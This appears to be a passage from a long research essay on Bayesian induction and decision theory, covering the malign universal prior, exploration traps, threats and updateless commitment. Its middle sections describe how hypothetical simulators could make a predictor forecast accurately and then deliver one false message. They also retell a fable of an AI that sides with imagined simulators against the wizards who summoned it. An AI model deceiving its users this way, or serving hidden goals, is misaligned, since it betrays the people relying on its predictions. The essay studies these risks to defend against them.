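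For every computable approximation, Putnam's recipe produces a computable sequence to which that approximation gives probability zero, though a different approximation may give it a positive probability. Two agents with different approximations can therefore move towards complete disagreement while looking at the same data. Requiring all approximations to exclude the same sequences would mean assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur. The effect of a badly chosen language is thus sure to fade only for an agent that has unlimited computing power and never acts.

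### What it costs to test a dogma

An agent can break out of a dogma by experimenting even when it thinks it shouldn't. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on hypotheses drawn at random according to their probabilities. If the farmer did this every spring, he would have a one in eleven chance each time of treating his land as ordinary and planting wheat. He would have about a 94 percent chance of planting it within thirty years, and the first crop would end his belief in the curse. But an opponent who chose the farmer's language could have set the odds at a million to one, and the farmer would then take a million years on average to plant wheat.

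Leike and Hutter discuss a more thorough explorer called BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed. Its average performance approaches the best possible from wherever it finds itself, in any computable environment and with any language. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Some actions really are that harmful, such as eating a deadly mushroom or taking on a ruinous debt. The guarantee also allows the agent to fall into a trap. Once no action can earn it anything, all actions are equally good, so its performance counts as optimal. An opponent could set such traps for agents known to explore.

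The danger disappears in environments where an agent can always recover from a mistake. Leike and Hutter note that in a large class of these, an ordinary Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally without added exploration if it looks far enough ahead. If the farmer knew that no crop could permanently damage the land, he could rule out the curse. But he would have to know this before he started, because he can't learn it by growing beans.

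### Worlds inside short programs

A hostile hypothesis can also arise without anybody tampering with the language. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is malign, meaning that it gives substantial weight to hypotheses containing agents who shape its predictions for their own ends. Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) describes a situation in which this could matter. Some people give a predictor a stream of sensor data, and the next stretch will be the conclusions of a colleague who is about to spend a year thinking in a sealed room. If the predictor works, they can read those conclusions a year early.

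Many programs in the universal prior fit the data so far, and the intended ones describe our universe and the location of the sensor that records the data. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) describes how a hostile program could compete with them. The prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a short program can generate an entire world. Intelligent life may evolve in that world, study its physics, and conclude that a very short program could be producing everything it sees. If so, the world's inhabitants can influence what that program prints by controlling the part of their world that it reads out.

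The inhabitants then look for places in other universes where someone is using the universal prior to make an important decision. They work out what data that person has seen and arrange for their program to print the same data. Their program now fits the evidence as well as the programs that nobody is manipulating. When the sealed room closes, they have it print a message they chose, and the people outside read it as their colleague's conclusions.

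Xu gives an example of how an indirect program can be shorter than a direct one. He invents a version of Python in which the programmer must type every letter of a command ten times. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and one command runs such text as ordinary Python. For almost any task, the shortest program therefore uses that command and puts the rest in quotation marks. Similarly, if another universe is simple enough, running it and letting its inhabitants describe Earth might take fewer bits than describing Earth directly.

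Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then lie without containing an instruction to switch. The program contains only the rules of a world, whose inhabitants decide to be accurate first and dishonest later. This is a reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that just predicts correctly, because it needs the extra instruction.

The regret bound still limits how often the agent can be fooled this way, since the program that produced the false message loses its weight as soon as the true data arrive. But one false message at the right moment may be enough. If the people outside act on it immediately and call off the year of thinking, they will never see the data that would have exposed it.

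### Whether a hostile program is short enough

Xu makes rough guesses about the lengths involved, starting with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. In the most favourable language, the rules might take four bytes. A starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life might fit into an eight-by-eight square, or eight bytes, and a rule for reading out one cell at intervals might take two. Allowing for error, he suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes for a world with suitable inhabitants. He guesses that the data a real user would feed into the prior, which would reveal details such as the language in use and the importance of the decision, contain at least a million bytes of information.

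The inhabitants also gain by concentrating on the users who matter to them. They can ignore anyone whose language gives their own world little weight, and Xu guesses that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion. Perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important enough to influence. The inhabitants can therefore give each remaining target 10^9 to 10^12 times as much effort, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

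Suppose, using invented lengths, that the honest program takes 1,000 bits to describe our universe and 300 to pick out the sensor's data, for a total of 1,300. Describing the hostile world takes 1,020 bits. If its inhabitants chose their targets indiscriminately, picking out the same data would take another 300 bits, and the honest program would have about a million times more weight than the hostile one. By concentrating on particular targets, they save 35 bits, so the hostile program takes 1,285 bits and has about 33,000 times more weight than the honest one.

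If the hostile world took 1,060 bits instead of 1,020, however, the honest program would have about 33 million times more weight. The result depends on a few dozen bits, while Xu's range for the length of a hostile world covers almost 8,000. The programs' relative weight depends on the difference in their lengths, however much data they both explain. A hostile program that is 1,000 bytes longer than the honest one has 2^8,000 times less weight, even if both account for a million bytes of data.

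Xu can fairly reply that the argument needs only one world that is simple enough and has inhabitants who care. But nobody has given an example of such a world, so the figures show that an attack is conceivable without showing that it is likely.

The writer Wei Dai gives a version that avoids estimating the complexity of alien physics. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes him and calls the user's universe Predictoria and the attackers' universe Adversaria. Both have the same laws of physics and differ only in how they began. Adversaria's inhabitants build a trillion physical replicas of Predictoria's planet, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. The two hypotheses then have the following lengths:

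$$\text{original: laws} + \text{Predictoria's beginning} + \text{location of the planet}$$

$$\text{replica: laws} + \text{Adversaria's beginning} + \text{location of the replica}$$

The laws are the same in both cases, so they don't affect the comparison, and neither beginning has to be more complicated than the other. Wei Dai concludes that each replica should have about as much weight as the original, so the replicas together would have far more weight than the original.

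A large number of replicas isn't enough by itself to outweigh the original planet, because picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits. The replicas must also take up a larger share of the places that a short description might select. For instance, if a random description of a place selects the original planet once in 10^20 tries and some replica once in 10^8, the replicas together have 10^12 times the weight. That could happen if Adversaria's civilisation has filled its universe with replicas. Wei Dai acknowledges that civilisations would also have to be fairly likely to develop in this way.

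### What the inhabitants would have to know

Christiano later retold his argument as a story in a discussion under *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. In it, a very old civilisation discovers that its physics is equivalent to a tiny computing machine with 22 states. It knows from simulating vast numbers of other civilisations that perhaps one in a million uses this kind of machine to define simplicity, so it suspects that it may exist inside somebody's universal prior. It spends a tiny fraction of its resources on this possibility, which still amounts to a billion billion years of work, and never finds out whether it has succeeded.

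Michael Cohen objected that the inhabitants can't know which part of their world the program prints. If the machine has 80 instructions, and each might print a zero, a one or nothing, there are 3^80 possibilities. Nothing inside the world distinguishes them, because printing doesn't affect what happens there. The inhabitants would have to guess, which loses them about 127 bits no matter how intelligent they are. That would outweigh the 30 to 40 bits they gain by choosing their targets.

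Christiano replied that an honest program has the same problem. It needs elaborate instructions to find a particular camera on Earth, which is an accidental arrangement of matter on one planet. The inhabitants can ignore the parts of their world that they can't control and write the same message in many of the parts they can, such as the most energetic events in the universe or the positions of star-sized lumps of matter. He challenged Cohen to describe any rule that reads out the camera, and said he could then find a simpler one that reads out something a civilisation controls.

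This seems a good answer to the claim that guessing is hopeless, since the honest program's pointer takes bits to specify too. Christiano concedes that the camera has some advantages, because it exists earlier in history and in a world with fewer interesting things to confuse it with. He considers these advantages tiny. But time could be more of an obstacle. Wyeth's post reports Abram Demski's concern that specifying a very late moment in the hostile world may take many bits. Some enormous numbers, such as 10^1,000, have short descriptions, but a program that starts reading at such a time will find something useful only if the inhabitants anticipated that it would start then.

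Cohen also doubted that a sensible civilisation would behave as the story requires. Christiano had suggested that it might attempt the attack with a probability of only 1 percent, a penalty of about seven bits. Cohen answered that people with goals don't normally make decisions by lottery, and that if every step of the story needs a few bits of luck, the total becomes large. Christiano replied that a lottery is only one available strategy, and the inhabitants would use whichever works best.

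### Modelling a prior that nobody can compute

The inhabitants' universe runs on a computer program, so they can't compute the universal prior, and neither can anyone they simulate. At best, they can find people who use a practical approximation to it. Such an approximation can't run slow programs indefinitely, and it will probably favour fast ones. The hostile program is extremely slow, because it has to run an entire universe before it prints anything useful. The inhabitants could therefore influence the true universal prior and still have almost no influence on the approximations people actually use.

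The inhabitants of the hostile program also face a problem of self-reference. If they fully simulate a person whose approximation of the universal prior runs that program, their simulation contains a copy of themselves. The copy always runs more slowly than the original, so by the time the inhabitants see which of their outputs the person reads, they have already produced it.

Defenders of the argument answer that the inhabitants don't need a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what kind of advice it trusts without simulating the government and the other nine experts. A chess program can play well using a model of its opponent's search that is cruder than its own search, although in principle each side's reasoning contains the other's. Critics reply that here every layer approximates another approximation, and a small error at one level could become large a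 few levels up. Nobody has produced a formal model that settles the question. The objection does at least show that a proof about the exact universal prior would not automatically apply to anything a person could run.

Even with perfect knowledge, the inhabitants might decide against an attack, because simulating other universes would take enormous amounts of computing that they could use for things they value at home. Xu replies that the computing required is largely fixed while the number of possible targets is huge, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. But he accepts that an attack would take more computing if a user's decision depended on the exact details of history, because the inhabitants would then have to reproduce those details.

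If many civilisations try to influence the same decision in different directions, their efforts might cancel out, and none of them would bother. Xu answers that weight falls exponentially with length, so a world only ten bits simpler than its nearest rival has about 1,000 times more influence. If a hundred civilisations lived in equally simple worlds, each could try with a probability of 1 percent, or they could bargain and act together. Cancellation would also do little to help the person using the prior, because a hundred hostile programs with different messages would still take weight away from the honest one, and the prediction would turn into noise instead of the truth.

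### A mistake or good reasoning?

A commenter on Taylor's post says that if simulators really are likely to have made many copies of a person and to interfere with them, that person would be perfectly rational to take the possibility seriously and expect strange events. On this view, the prior's answer is correct, even though the question is odd. Cole Wyeth used to hold a similar view, and he explained in an April 2025 post why he changed his mind.

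Wyeth's reason is that the universal prior doesn't take into account that it is running on a computer. It treats its data as a sequence that could have come from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to an intelligent being or its machine. A hostile program can leave out much of this specification, because simulators are interested only in decision-makers. But anyone who makes predictions about our universe already knows that they are part of it, so the prior shouldn't treat data from a thinking being as unlikely. Because it does, the hostile program gains weight by accounting for where the data come from.

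Kosoy makes a similar diagnosis with a fable in her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. It quickly understands the world's laws, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being rather than anyone or anything else in that world. Then it realises that anybody simulating the world would focus on the one mind whose decisions matter. It concludes that it is in a simulation and sets out to please the simulators instead of the wizards.

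According to Kosoy, three things make an agent vulnerable in this way: a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to reason about other universes, and hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations. She calls the last of these cartesianism, and thinks a reliable defence probably has to remove it. An agent needs the other two to be powerful, so in her view the problem isn't limited to the universal prior.

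One reader replied that he couldn't imagine being more than 95 percent confident in any such argument, and that no theory about other universes would persuade him to harm his family. He suggested building a machine that holds back whenever its motives conflict, then either looks for a plan that seems good in every way or asks a person for help. The response was that a machine that stops at every small conflict will never do anything, but that if it tolerates small conflicts, this safeguard won't stop the hostile hypotheses. They would appear so much more probable than the honest ones that the machine would detect almost no conflict.

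Wyeth now thinks the argument isn't obviously flawed, but he still doubts its conclusion. For it to hold, Adversaria has to be simple, and its inhabitants must evolve naturally and fairly early, because a program that had to describe intelligence explicitly would do better to point directly at the user. The inhabitants must also care a great deal about other universes, have plenty of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals they find hard to model. Predictoria has to be computable too, and the person using the prior must be able to reason about Adversaria.

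The attackers' position also weakens over time, because each crucial moment that passes without interference is evidence that no one will interfere. Wei Dai suggests they could get around this by abandoning each simulation after they interfere and starting another from an untouched copy. Wyeth expects the user's fear to fade eventually, since only a limited number of moments have descriptions short enough to stand out, but he says this could take many years. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

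### Correcting for the agent's own location

If the hostile program's advantage comes from information that the honest program has to spell out, the agent could supply that information to every hypothesis. The information is that the data go to someone using this prior, with this language, for an important decision. In the example with invented lengths, the honest program would then also save 35 bits. It would take 1,265 bits against the hostile program's 1,285, and have about a million times more weight. The commenter who defended taking simulators seriously suggests letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code in few bits, so that "the place where this code is running" becomes a short description.

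Taylor explains that the attackers could respond by building many copies of the corrected predictor and feeding each one the data the human users have collected so far, followed by a message from the attackers. If 999 of every 1,000 predictors that have seen these data belong to the attackers, the corrected predictor gives their message a probability of 99.9 percent when it estimates which of them it is. Excluding simulations wouldn't help, because the attackers could use real planets, which Taylor calls zoos. On each one, a real person sits in a sealed room while tiny machines influence what that person writes.

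A zoo planet might still affect less of the universe than the real Earth does, so Taylor considers giving more weight to predictors whose users will affect more of it. If there are 1,000 zoo planets and the real Earth will influence a million times as much as any one of them, this raises the real Earth's share of the weight from about 0.1 percent to 99.9 percent. But the agent must know which parts of the universe are important before it has learned anything about the universe. If its measure of importance is wrong, the attackers can give the zoo planets control of a worthless region that the measure rates highly. Taylor is pessimistic about finding a good measure in advance, and reports that Christiano was too.

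The same commenter says that an agent with the right goals wouldn't need a separate measure, since it would naturally care most about the case in which its actions matter. But the commenter admits that the problem returns if the agent learns its goals by watching a human teacher, because the attackers can distort its predictions of what the teacher will do.

Weighting by importance also conflicts with the leverage penalty, the usual defence against Pascal's mugging. The penalty divides the probability of a claim by the number of people whose fate the agent would decide, and the importance weight largely cancels this by multiplying by roughly the same number. If the agent built this weight into its beliefs, a mugger could again win by naming a larger number. To prevent this, the agent would have to apply the weight only when choosing between copies of itself, but the mugger could then claim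 to control those copies.

### Penalising computation

The speed prior charges programs for the time they take as well as for their length. A program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps gets a weight in proportion to

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}$$

so every doubling of its running time costs it one bit. Suppose a hostile program needs 10^100 steps to run its universe, while an honest program that models only the sealed room needs 10^30. The hostile program loses 332 bits and the honest one about 100. The difference of 232 bits is several times larger than everything the attackers gain by choosing their targets.

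The penalty also applies to true theories that take a long time to run. If an exact simulation of our physics takes 10^100 steps and some false theory takes 10^30, the agent needs 232 extra bits of unmanipulated evidence before it prefers the true one. It would often keep the false theory wherever the two made nearly the same predictions.

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* doesn't think this matters much. He would consider only programs up to a certain length and running time, and give them all equal weight before seeing any data. The resulting predictor is computable, and its total loss exceeds that of any efficient program in its list by at most about the length of that program's description. He admits that the true laws of physics might not be on the list, but says most of science consists of finding approximations that take less computation anyway.

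His critics worry that the best program found by such a search might itself be a general method of prediction, with its own prior and possibly its own goals. The bound on total loss doesn't exclude this, because a program with goals can predict accurately for any length of time before making one false prediction that serves them. It can also make false predictions about the results of actions that the agent is unlikely to take, and so unlikely to check. The farmer's curse is a belief of this kind.

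Taylor gives another reason why a speed penalty may not work. A hostile hypothesis could be a short, fast program that reasons in general terms about what simulators probably want and predicts accordingly, without simulating an alien universe in full. A commenter questions this, because the program would apparently still have to simulate the aliens to find out what message they would send. The discussion doesn't settle whether a fast program could guess the message without simulating them, which seems to be the crux. Xu adds Evan Hubinger's argument that even a prior that favours fast programs can let in slow components. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a good method and then use it, and a search that has to be quick may settle for a method that wastes time. That time could go towards serving somebody's goals.

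A more severe prior would penalize every step of computation separately. Taylor reports Christiano's view that neural networks are probably benign if they don't share weights, meaning that each step of their calculation needs its own parameter. A hostile universe would then need a prohibitively long description, but so would any simple rule that has to be applied many times. If each step adds one bit, a rule that takes a million steps needs a million bits, even if a person could state it in one line.

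### Making the prior hard to predict

Xu also suggests choosing the programming language at random, for example by making the choice depend on very precise details of history. The attackers could then no longer target users whose language favours their world. If the user picks from n equally likely languages and only one of them suits a given civilisation, that civilisation loses log₂ n bits. Cancelling the 20 to 30 bits that Xu attributes to the choice of language would take between a million and a billion languages. The attackers would still keep the roughly ten bits they gain by concentrating on important decisions.

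The drawback of this protection is that the user will sometimes draw an inconvenient language. If the least suitable one needs a 200-bit interpreter to run ordinary programs, learning with it can take up to about 200 bits more evidence. A list of a billion languages might also include a dogmatic one, whose effects would never wear off. Xu adds that the defence fails if the attackers can simulate the relevant history with little computation, or if civilisations that favour different languages agree to help one another.

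A user might instead resolve never to do what simulators want, so that simulators would have no reason to simulate anyone. Someone proposed this in the discussion of Wyeth's post, and others asked how the agent would know when to apply such a rule. To the agent, a hostile hypothesis looks like any other belief about how the world works, and the agent needs such beliefs to decide what to do.

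## Threats, and commitments not to respond to evidence

A blackmailer is easier to recognise than a simulator, because he has to announce himself to get paid. But he may be telling the truth, so an agent can't rely on doubt to protect itself. The agent would often do better if it had never heard the threat, or if everyone knew in advance that hearing it wouldn't change what the agent did. This is surprising, because a well-known theorem implies that free information can't make an agent worse off on average.

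### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published his proof in 1967. An agent has to choose an act and can first learn the answer to some question for free. "Free" means that the answer changes only the agent's beliefs, so the same acts remain available and lead to the same outcomes. Call the act that looks best now a*. Whatever answer E the agent receives, it can still choose a*, so the act it does choose must look at least as good by its new probabilities. Averaging over the possible answers gives

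$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a \mid E)\;\ge\;\sum_E p(E)\,\mathrm{EU}(a^{*}\mid E)\;=\;\mathrm{EU}(a^{*})$$

where EU(a | E) is the expected utility of act a given E. The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of acting now. They are equal only if some act is best whatever the answer turns out to be.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* describes two horses that are equally likely to win a race. A bet on either one wins $1 or loses $2, so the agent would rather not bet. But one horse wins three times in four when it rains, and the other does when it is sunny. After hearing an accurate weather forecast, the agent can bet on the likelier winner and expect to gain 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2, or 25 cents.

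Bradley and Steele (2015) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad* that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise probabilities in general. In cases of dilation, for example, an agent with a credal set may prefer not to look at a coin. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, finds that the theorem can also fail when an inquiry is biased.

The proof also assumes that the agent will update correctly and that p(E), the chance of receiving each answer, doesn't depend on how the agent would react to it. Manipulators can exploit both assumptions.

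### An agent that may overreact

Neth points out that the agent must both update correctly and be certain beforehand that it will. His example is Ann, who can watch one toss of a coin with an unknown bias before betting on the next. If she sees heads, her probability of heads on the next toss should be two thirds. An ordinary bet on heads, which wins or loses 1, is then worth one third. A reckless bet, which wins 2 or loses 10, is worth −2.

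Ann suspects that she would overreact to the toss, become 90 percent confident, and take the reckless bet. (At exactly 90 percent the two bets look equally good, so she would have to be slightly more confident than that.) If ε is her probability of overreacting, watching the toss is worth

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{3} - 2\varepsilon$$

which is negative when ε is above one seventh. Ann should then refuse to watch, even if she would in fact have updated perfectly. Neth uses the same reasoning to explain why it can be rational to avoid a manipulative person who tells only the truth. Such a person can pick the facts most likely to make the listener overreact.

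If Ann refuses to watch, she gives up an expected gain of one third in every case where she would have updated correctly. She would do better to rule out the reckless bets first and then watch. Even if she overreacted, the best bet left would be the ordinary one, so she would expect to gain one third either way. This protects her while still letting her see all the evidence, but she has to know in advance which bets to rule out.

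Doubts about one's own updating also affect the usual case for coherence. In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth (2023) argues that these doubts can lead an agent to make a series of choices that together guarantee a loss, and that doing so need not be irrational.

### The cost of being willing to pay

Threats violate the other assumption, because a threatener chooses targets by guessing how they will react. Suppose each threatener demands 10 and does damage worth 100 if he isn't paid. Calculating threateners approach only people they expect to pay, while stubborn ones approach everybody and carry out the threat whenever someone refuses.

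If everyone knows that the agent pays, both groups threaten it and it loses 10 each time. If everyone knows that it refuses, the calculating threateners leave it alone and it loses 100 to each stubborn one. With a share s of calculating threateners, refusing is better on average when

$$100(1-s) < 10$$

which means that s has to be above 90 percent.

| Share of calculating threateners | Loss per 100 threateners if the agent pays | Loss per 100 threateners if it refuses |
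|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 100 |

Suppose the share is 95 percent. An agent that hears each threat and then chooses its best response pays 10 every time. An agent known to be unable to receive messages loses only 5 on average, so free and true information leaves the first agent worse off by 5 per threatener. Good's proof doesn't apply because p(E) is no longer fixed. A given threatener makes a threat with probability 100 percent if the agent would pay and 5 percent if the agent would refuse.

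The policy of refusal is hard to keep to, because only stubborn threateners will threaten an agent known for refusing, and paying one of them would save the agent 90. But if the agent makes an exception for stubborn threateners, calculating ones will pretend to be stubborn.

The agent's reputation also has to be accurate. Suppose calculating threateners sometimes mistake it for someone who pays, and then carry out the threat when it refuses, to protect their own reputations. When 95 percent of threateners are calculating, refusing is better only if they make this mistake less than about 5 percent of the time.

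The 90 percent threshold depends on the amounts. If the damage were 10,000 and the demand still 10, the share would have to be above 99.9 percent. A policy of refusal therefore doesn't by itself deal with someone who, like Pascal's mugger, can threaten unlimited harm.

An agent that always pays can't learn what share of threateners are calculating, because calculating threateners and the rest all threaten it, collect the money and leave. It could learn by refusing for a while and counting how many threats still arrive, but this is expensive if refusing turns out to be the wrong policy. If half of the threateners are calculating, a policy of refusing costs about 1,000 over 20 would-be threateners, compared with 200 for paying. Whether the agent starts refusing therefore depends on its prior about threateners.

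### Believing a threat and refusing anyway

An agent could make itself refuse threats by lowering its prior that they will be carried out. It will keep its 10 if it gives every threat less than a 10 percent chance of being carried out. But if a man then threatens to burn down its barn, the agent won't believe him and will leave its animals inside.

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, even when later evidence favours a different action. It can believe that the barn is going to burn, move the animals out, call the police and still refuse to pay. The threat changes its beliefs as much as it would change anyone's, but does not affect whether it pays. The sceptical judge had a similar choice between using a false prior and keeping to an announced rule.

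In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (UDT is short for updateless decision theory), Wyeth illustrates the idea with a perfect predictor that tosses a coin. On tails, it offers the agent 10 dollars. On heads, it pays the agent 1,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have turned down the 10 on tails. Before the toss, turning down the 10 is worth 500 dollars on average and taking it is worth 5. An updateless agent therefore turns down the 10 even after the coin has landed tails, when doing so gains nothing in the actual world.

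In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024), Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning how the coin landed. He says that learning, for such an agent, means reacting to news in the way its past self would have wanted. The exception is when someone would punish the agent just for knowing something, and Yudkowsky thinks that person would lose by doing so.

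This restores a version of Good's theorem for policies. An informed agent can always adopt a policy of ignoring what it learns, so its best policy is at least as good as an uninformed agent's best policy, provided that others respond to the policy and not to the fact that the agent is informed. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow give the related advice that an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking for the answer before acting is rational only when it is a way to do this.

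### What an early policy costs

An updateless agent must evaluate policies using its prior, and the earlier it fixes a policy, the less it knows. Suppose it is confident that 95 percent of threateners are calculating and decides to refuse them all, but the true share is 80 percent. It will lose an average of 20 per threatener, twice what it would lose by paying.

An ordinary Bayesian agent would recover from this mistake once it had enough evidence, but an agent with a fixed policy can receive the same evidence, realise that it was wrong about threateners, and go on refusing. Because no amount of evidence changes what this agent does, the number of bits needed to overcome its prior no longer measures the harm the prior does.

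The agent's commitment could include a condition for changing its mind. For example, it might refuse to pay until threateners have done the damage 20 times, and pay from then on. But someone who knows this can do the damage 20 times himself. If each attack costs him 5, he spends 100 and recovers it from the first ten payments he receives.

Martín Soto argues that this trade-off is unavoidable. An agent that lets its actions depend on evidence can respond well to its situation, but others can exploit that dependence. In his answer to Yudkowsky, Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. The difficulty is deciding which information should affect its actions, and he says that no rule works for every prior. Soto seems right, because Yudkowsky's agent does what its past self would have wanted, and that past self may have known almost nothing about threateners.

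A simple policy can also make the agent ignore honest warnings. A mechanic who says "pay me 10 for new brakes or you'll have an accident that costs you 100" presents the same payoffs as the blackmailer. If 95 percent of threateners are calculating, refusing everyone saves the agent 500 per 100 threateners. But each honest warning it ignores costs it 90, so six of them per 100 threateners wipe out the gain.

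The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that a person who says "I will do this unless you do that" is making a threat if doing it would be worse for both sides, and giving a warning if it would be worse only for the listener. A landlord who says he will let a flat to someone else unless he gets the rent by Friday is giving a warning, because he loses nothing by doing so, and the listener's reputation for refusing won't deter him. Parfit's test requires the listener to know what the speaker stands to lose, which some speakers hide, as when a racketeer tries to make a threat sound like a warning by remarking that a shop looks easy to burn.

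### Learning first and committing later

Wyeth objects to building agents that are updateless from the start. He argues that such an agent sacrifices value in this universe for benefits in universes that don't exist. If it started from something like the universal prior, it might make these sacrifices for a great many imaginary universes, a problem he compares to the influence of simulators on that prior. An agent that updates would eventually learn which universe it was in and stop making them, but Wyeth complains that an updateless agent's "prior never washes out".

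He accepts that a sufficiently powerful agent would want to stop updating in its future decisions, but he sees no strong reason for it to undo the updates it has already made. If it had already learned that the coin landed tails when it first heard about the predictor's offer, its best option then seems to be taking the 10 dollars. He therefore wants agents to learn a good deal before they make any irreversible commitment. Designers could prevent them from rewriting themselves until then, or give them a prior that makes them cautious about doing so.

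Wyeth suggests that people who want to be updateless start from a recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know when they decide. He also thinks people hardly ever face problems like the predictor's coin, so ordinary updating serves them very well. This seems too strong for threats, since a blackmailer who sizes up his victim is a rough predictor. But people who meet the same blackmailers repeatedly can usually protect themselves by building a reputation.

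Wyeth's earlier post, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, also gives a reason for caution, suggesting that pursuing consistency can, at the extremes, conflict with learning. An answer to the question *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* grants that it would help if the agent's prior allowed for its own gaps. But it argues that "eventually your prior needs to end", and that this happens long before the agent knows enough to commit itself for ever.

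Waiting is also risky, because calculating threateners can profit from the agent until it commits. Because they have a reason to reach the agent early, it has a reason to commit even sooner.

### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen when several agents reason in this way. It concerns agents that consider only the consequences of their acts and ignore how they came to face those consequences. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can beat such an agent by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

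Suppose that the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10, that nothing happens if both swerve, and that a crash costs each driver 100. A driver can commit to going straight without looking, or look first and swerve. If q is the chance that the other driver has already committed, committing is better when

$$10(1-q) - 100q > -10q$$

which means that q has to be below 10 percent. If both drivers put it at 5 percent, both throw away their steering wheels and crash. Each followed the policy that looked best from its prior, and either could have avoided the crash by looking.

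According to Kokotajlo, which agent wins depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it chooses, so the first to commit by the clock doesn't necessarily win. He also describes two agents that both resolve to punish bullies but use slightly different formulas to decide which demands are fair. When they meet many years later, each regards the other as a bully and they go to war.

Kokotajlo worries about AI systems that could bind themselves by altering their own code. People find it much harder to bind themselves. When a friend of his was a toddler, she used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and he is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything. He answers the objection that no sensible agent would commit itself so rashly by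 arguing that the pressure to commit early makes agents do so before they know enough to be sensible.

Yudkowsky thinks that only foolish agents get caught in such races. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 and get nothing if they disagree. One demands 6 and claims to be committed to it. The other considers 5 fair, so it accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths. The first agent then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for 5. This works no matter which agent committed first. If they honestly disagree about what is fair, about one deal in six fails, which is far better than a war.

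But an agent that thinks 6 is fair could use the same method to punish the other for insisting on 5. Soto knows of no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would all arrive at the same idea of fairness. He also doubts that greater intelligence would be enough to solve the problem. Improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat a human, but doesn't help it beat a copy of itself.

A commenter on Soto's post suggests that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and could still turn down the 10 dollars in Wyeth's example. Soto replies that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation, and that other agents might still try to gain by committing before they think. The commenter accepts that this proposal would lose some value in unusual cases, but thinks avoiding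 the complications is worth that loss.

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposed another approach, in which an agent commits to resisting threats before it begins to model the other side. The other side would then find the agent already committed and gain nothing by threatening it. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is that if both sides race to commit and their commitments conflict slightly, the method could keep the conflict from becoming a disaster. Like throwing away the steering wheel without looking in a game of chicken, the original plan is safe only if the other side hasn't done the same.

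In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how a conflict would play out that leave every side at least as well off, whoever would have won. For example, the agent and the threateners might agree in advance that a refused demand will lead to damage of 20 instead of 100. Threateners could benefit too if the smaller attack is easier for them to carry out, but only if the agent pays exactly as often as before. The agreement lowers the share of threateners who must be calculating for refusing to be better than paying, from nine in ten to half. An agent that puts the share at 80 percent would have paid before the agreement but would now be tempted to refuse, and threateners who expect this will not agree to the change.
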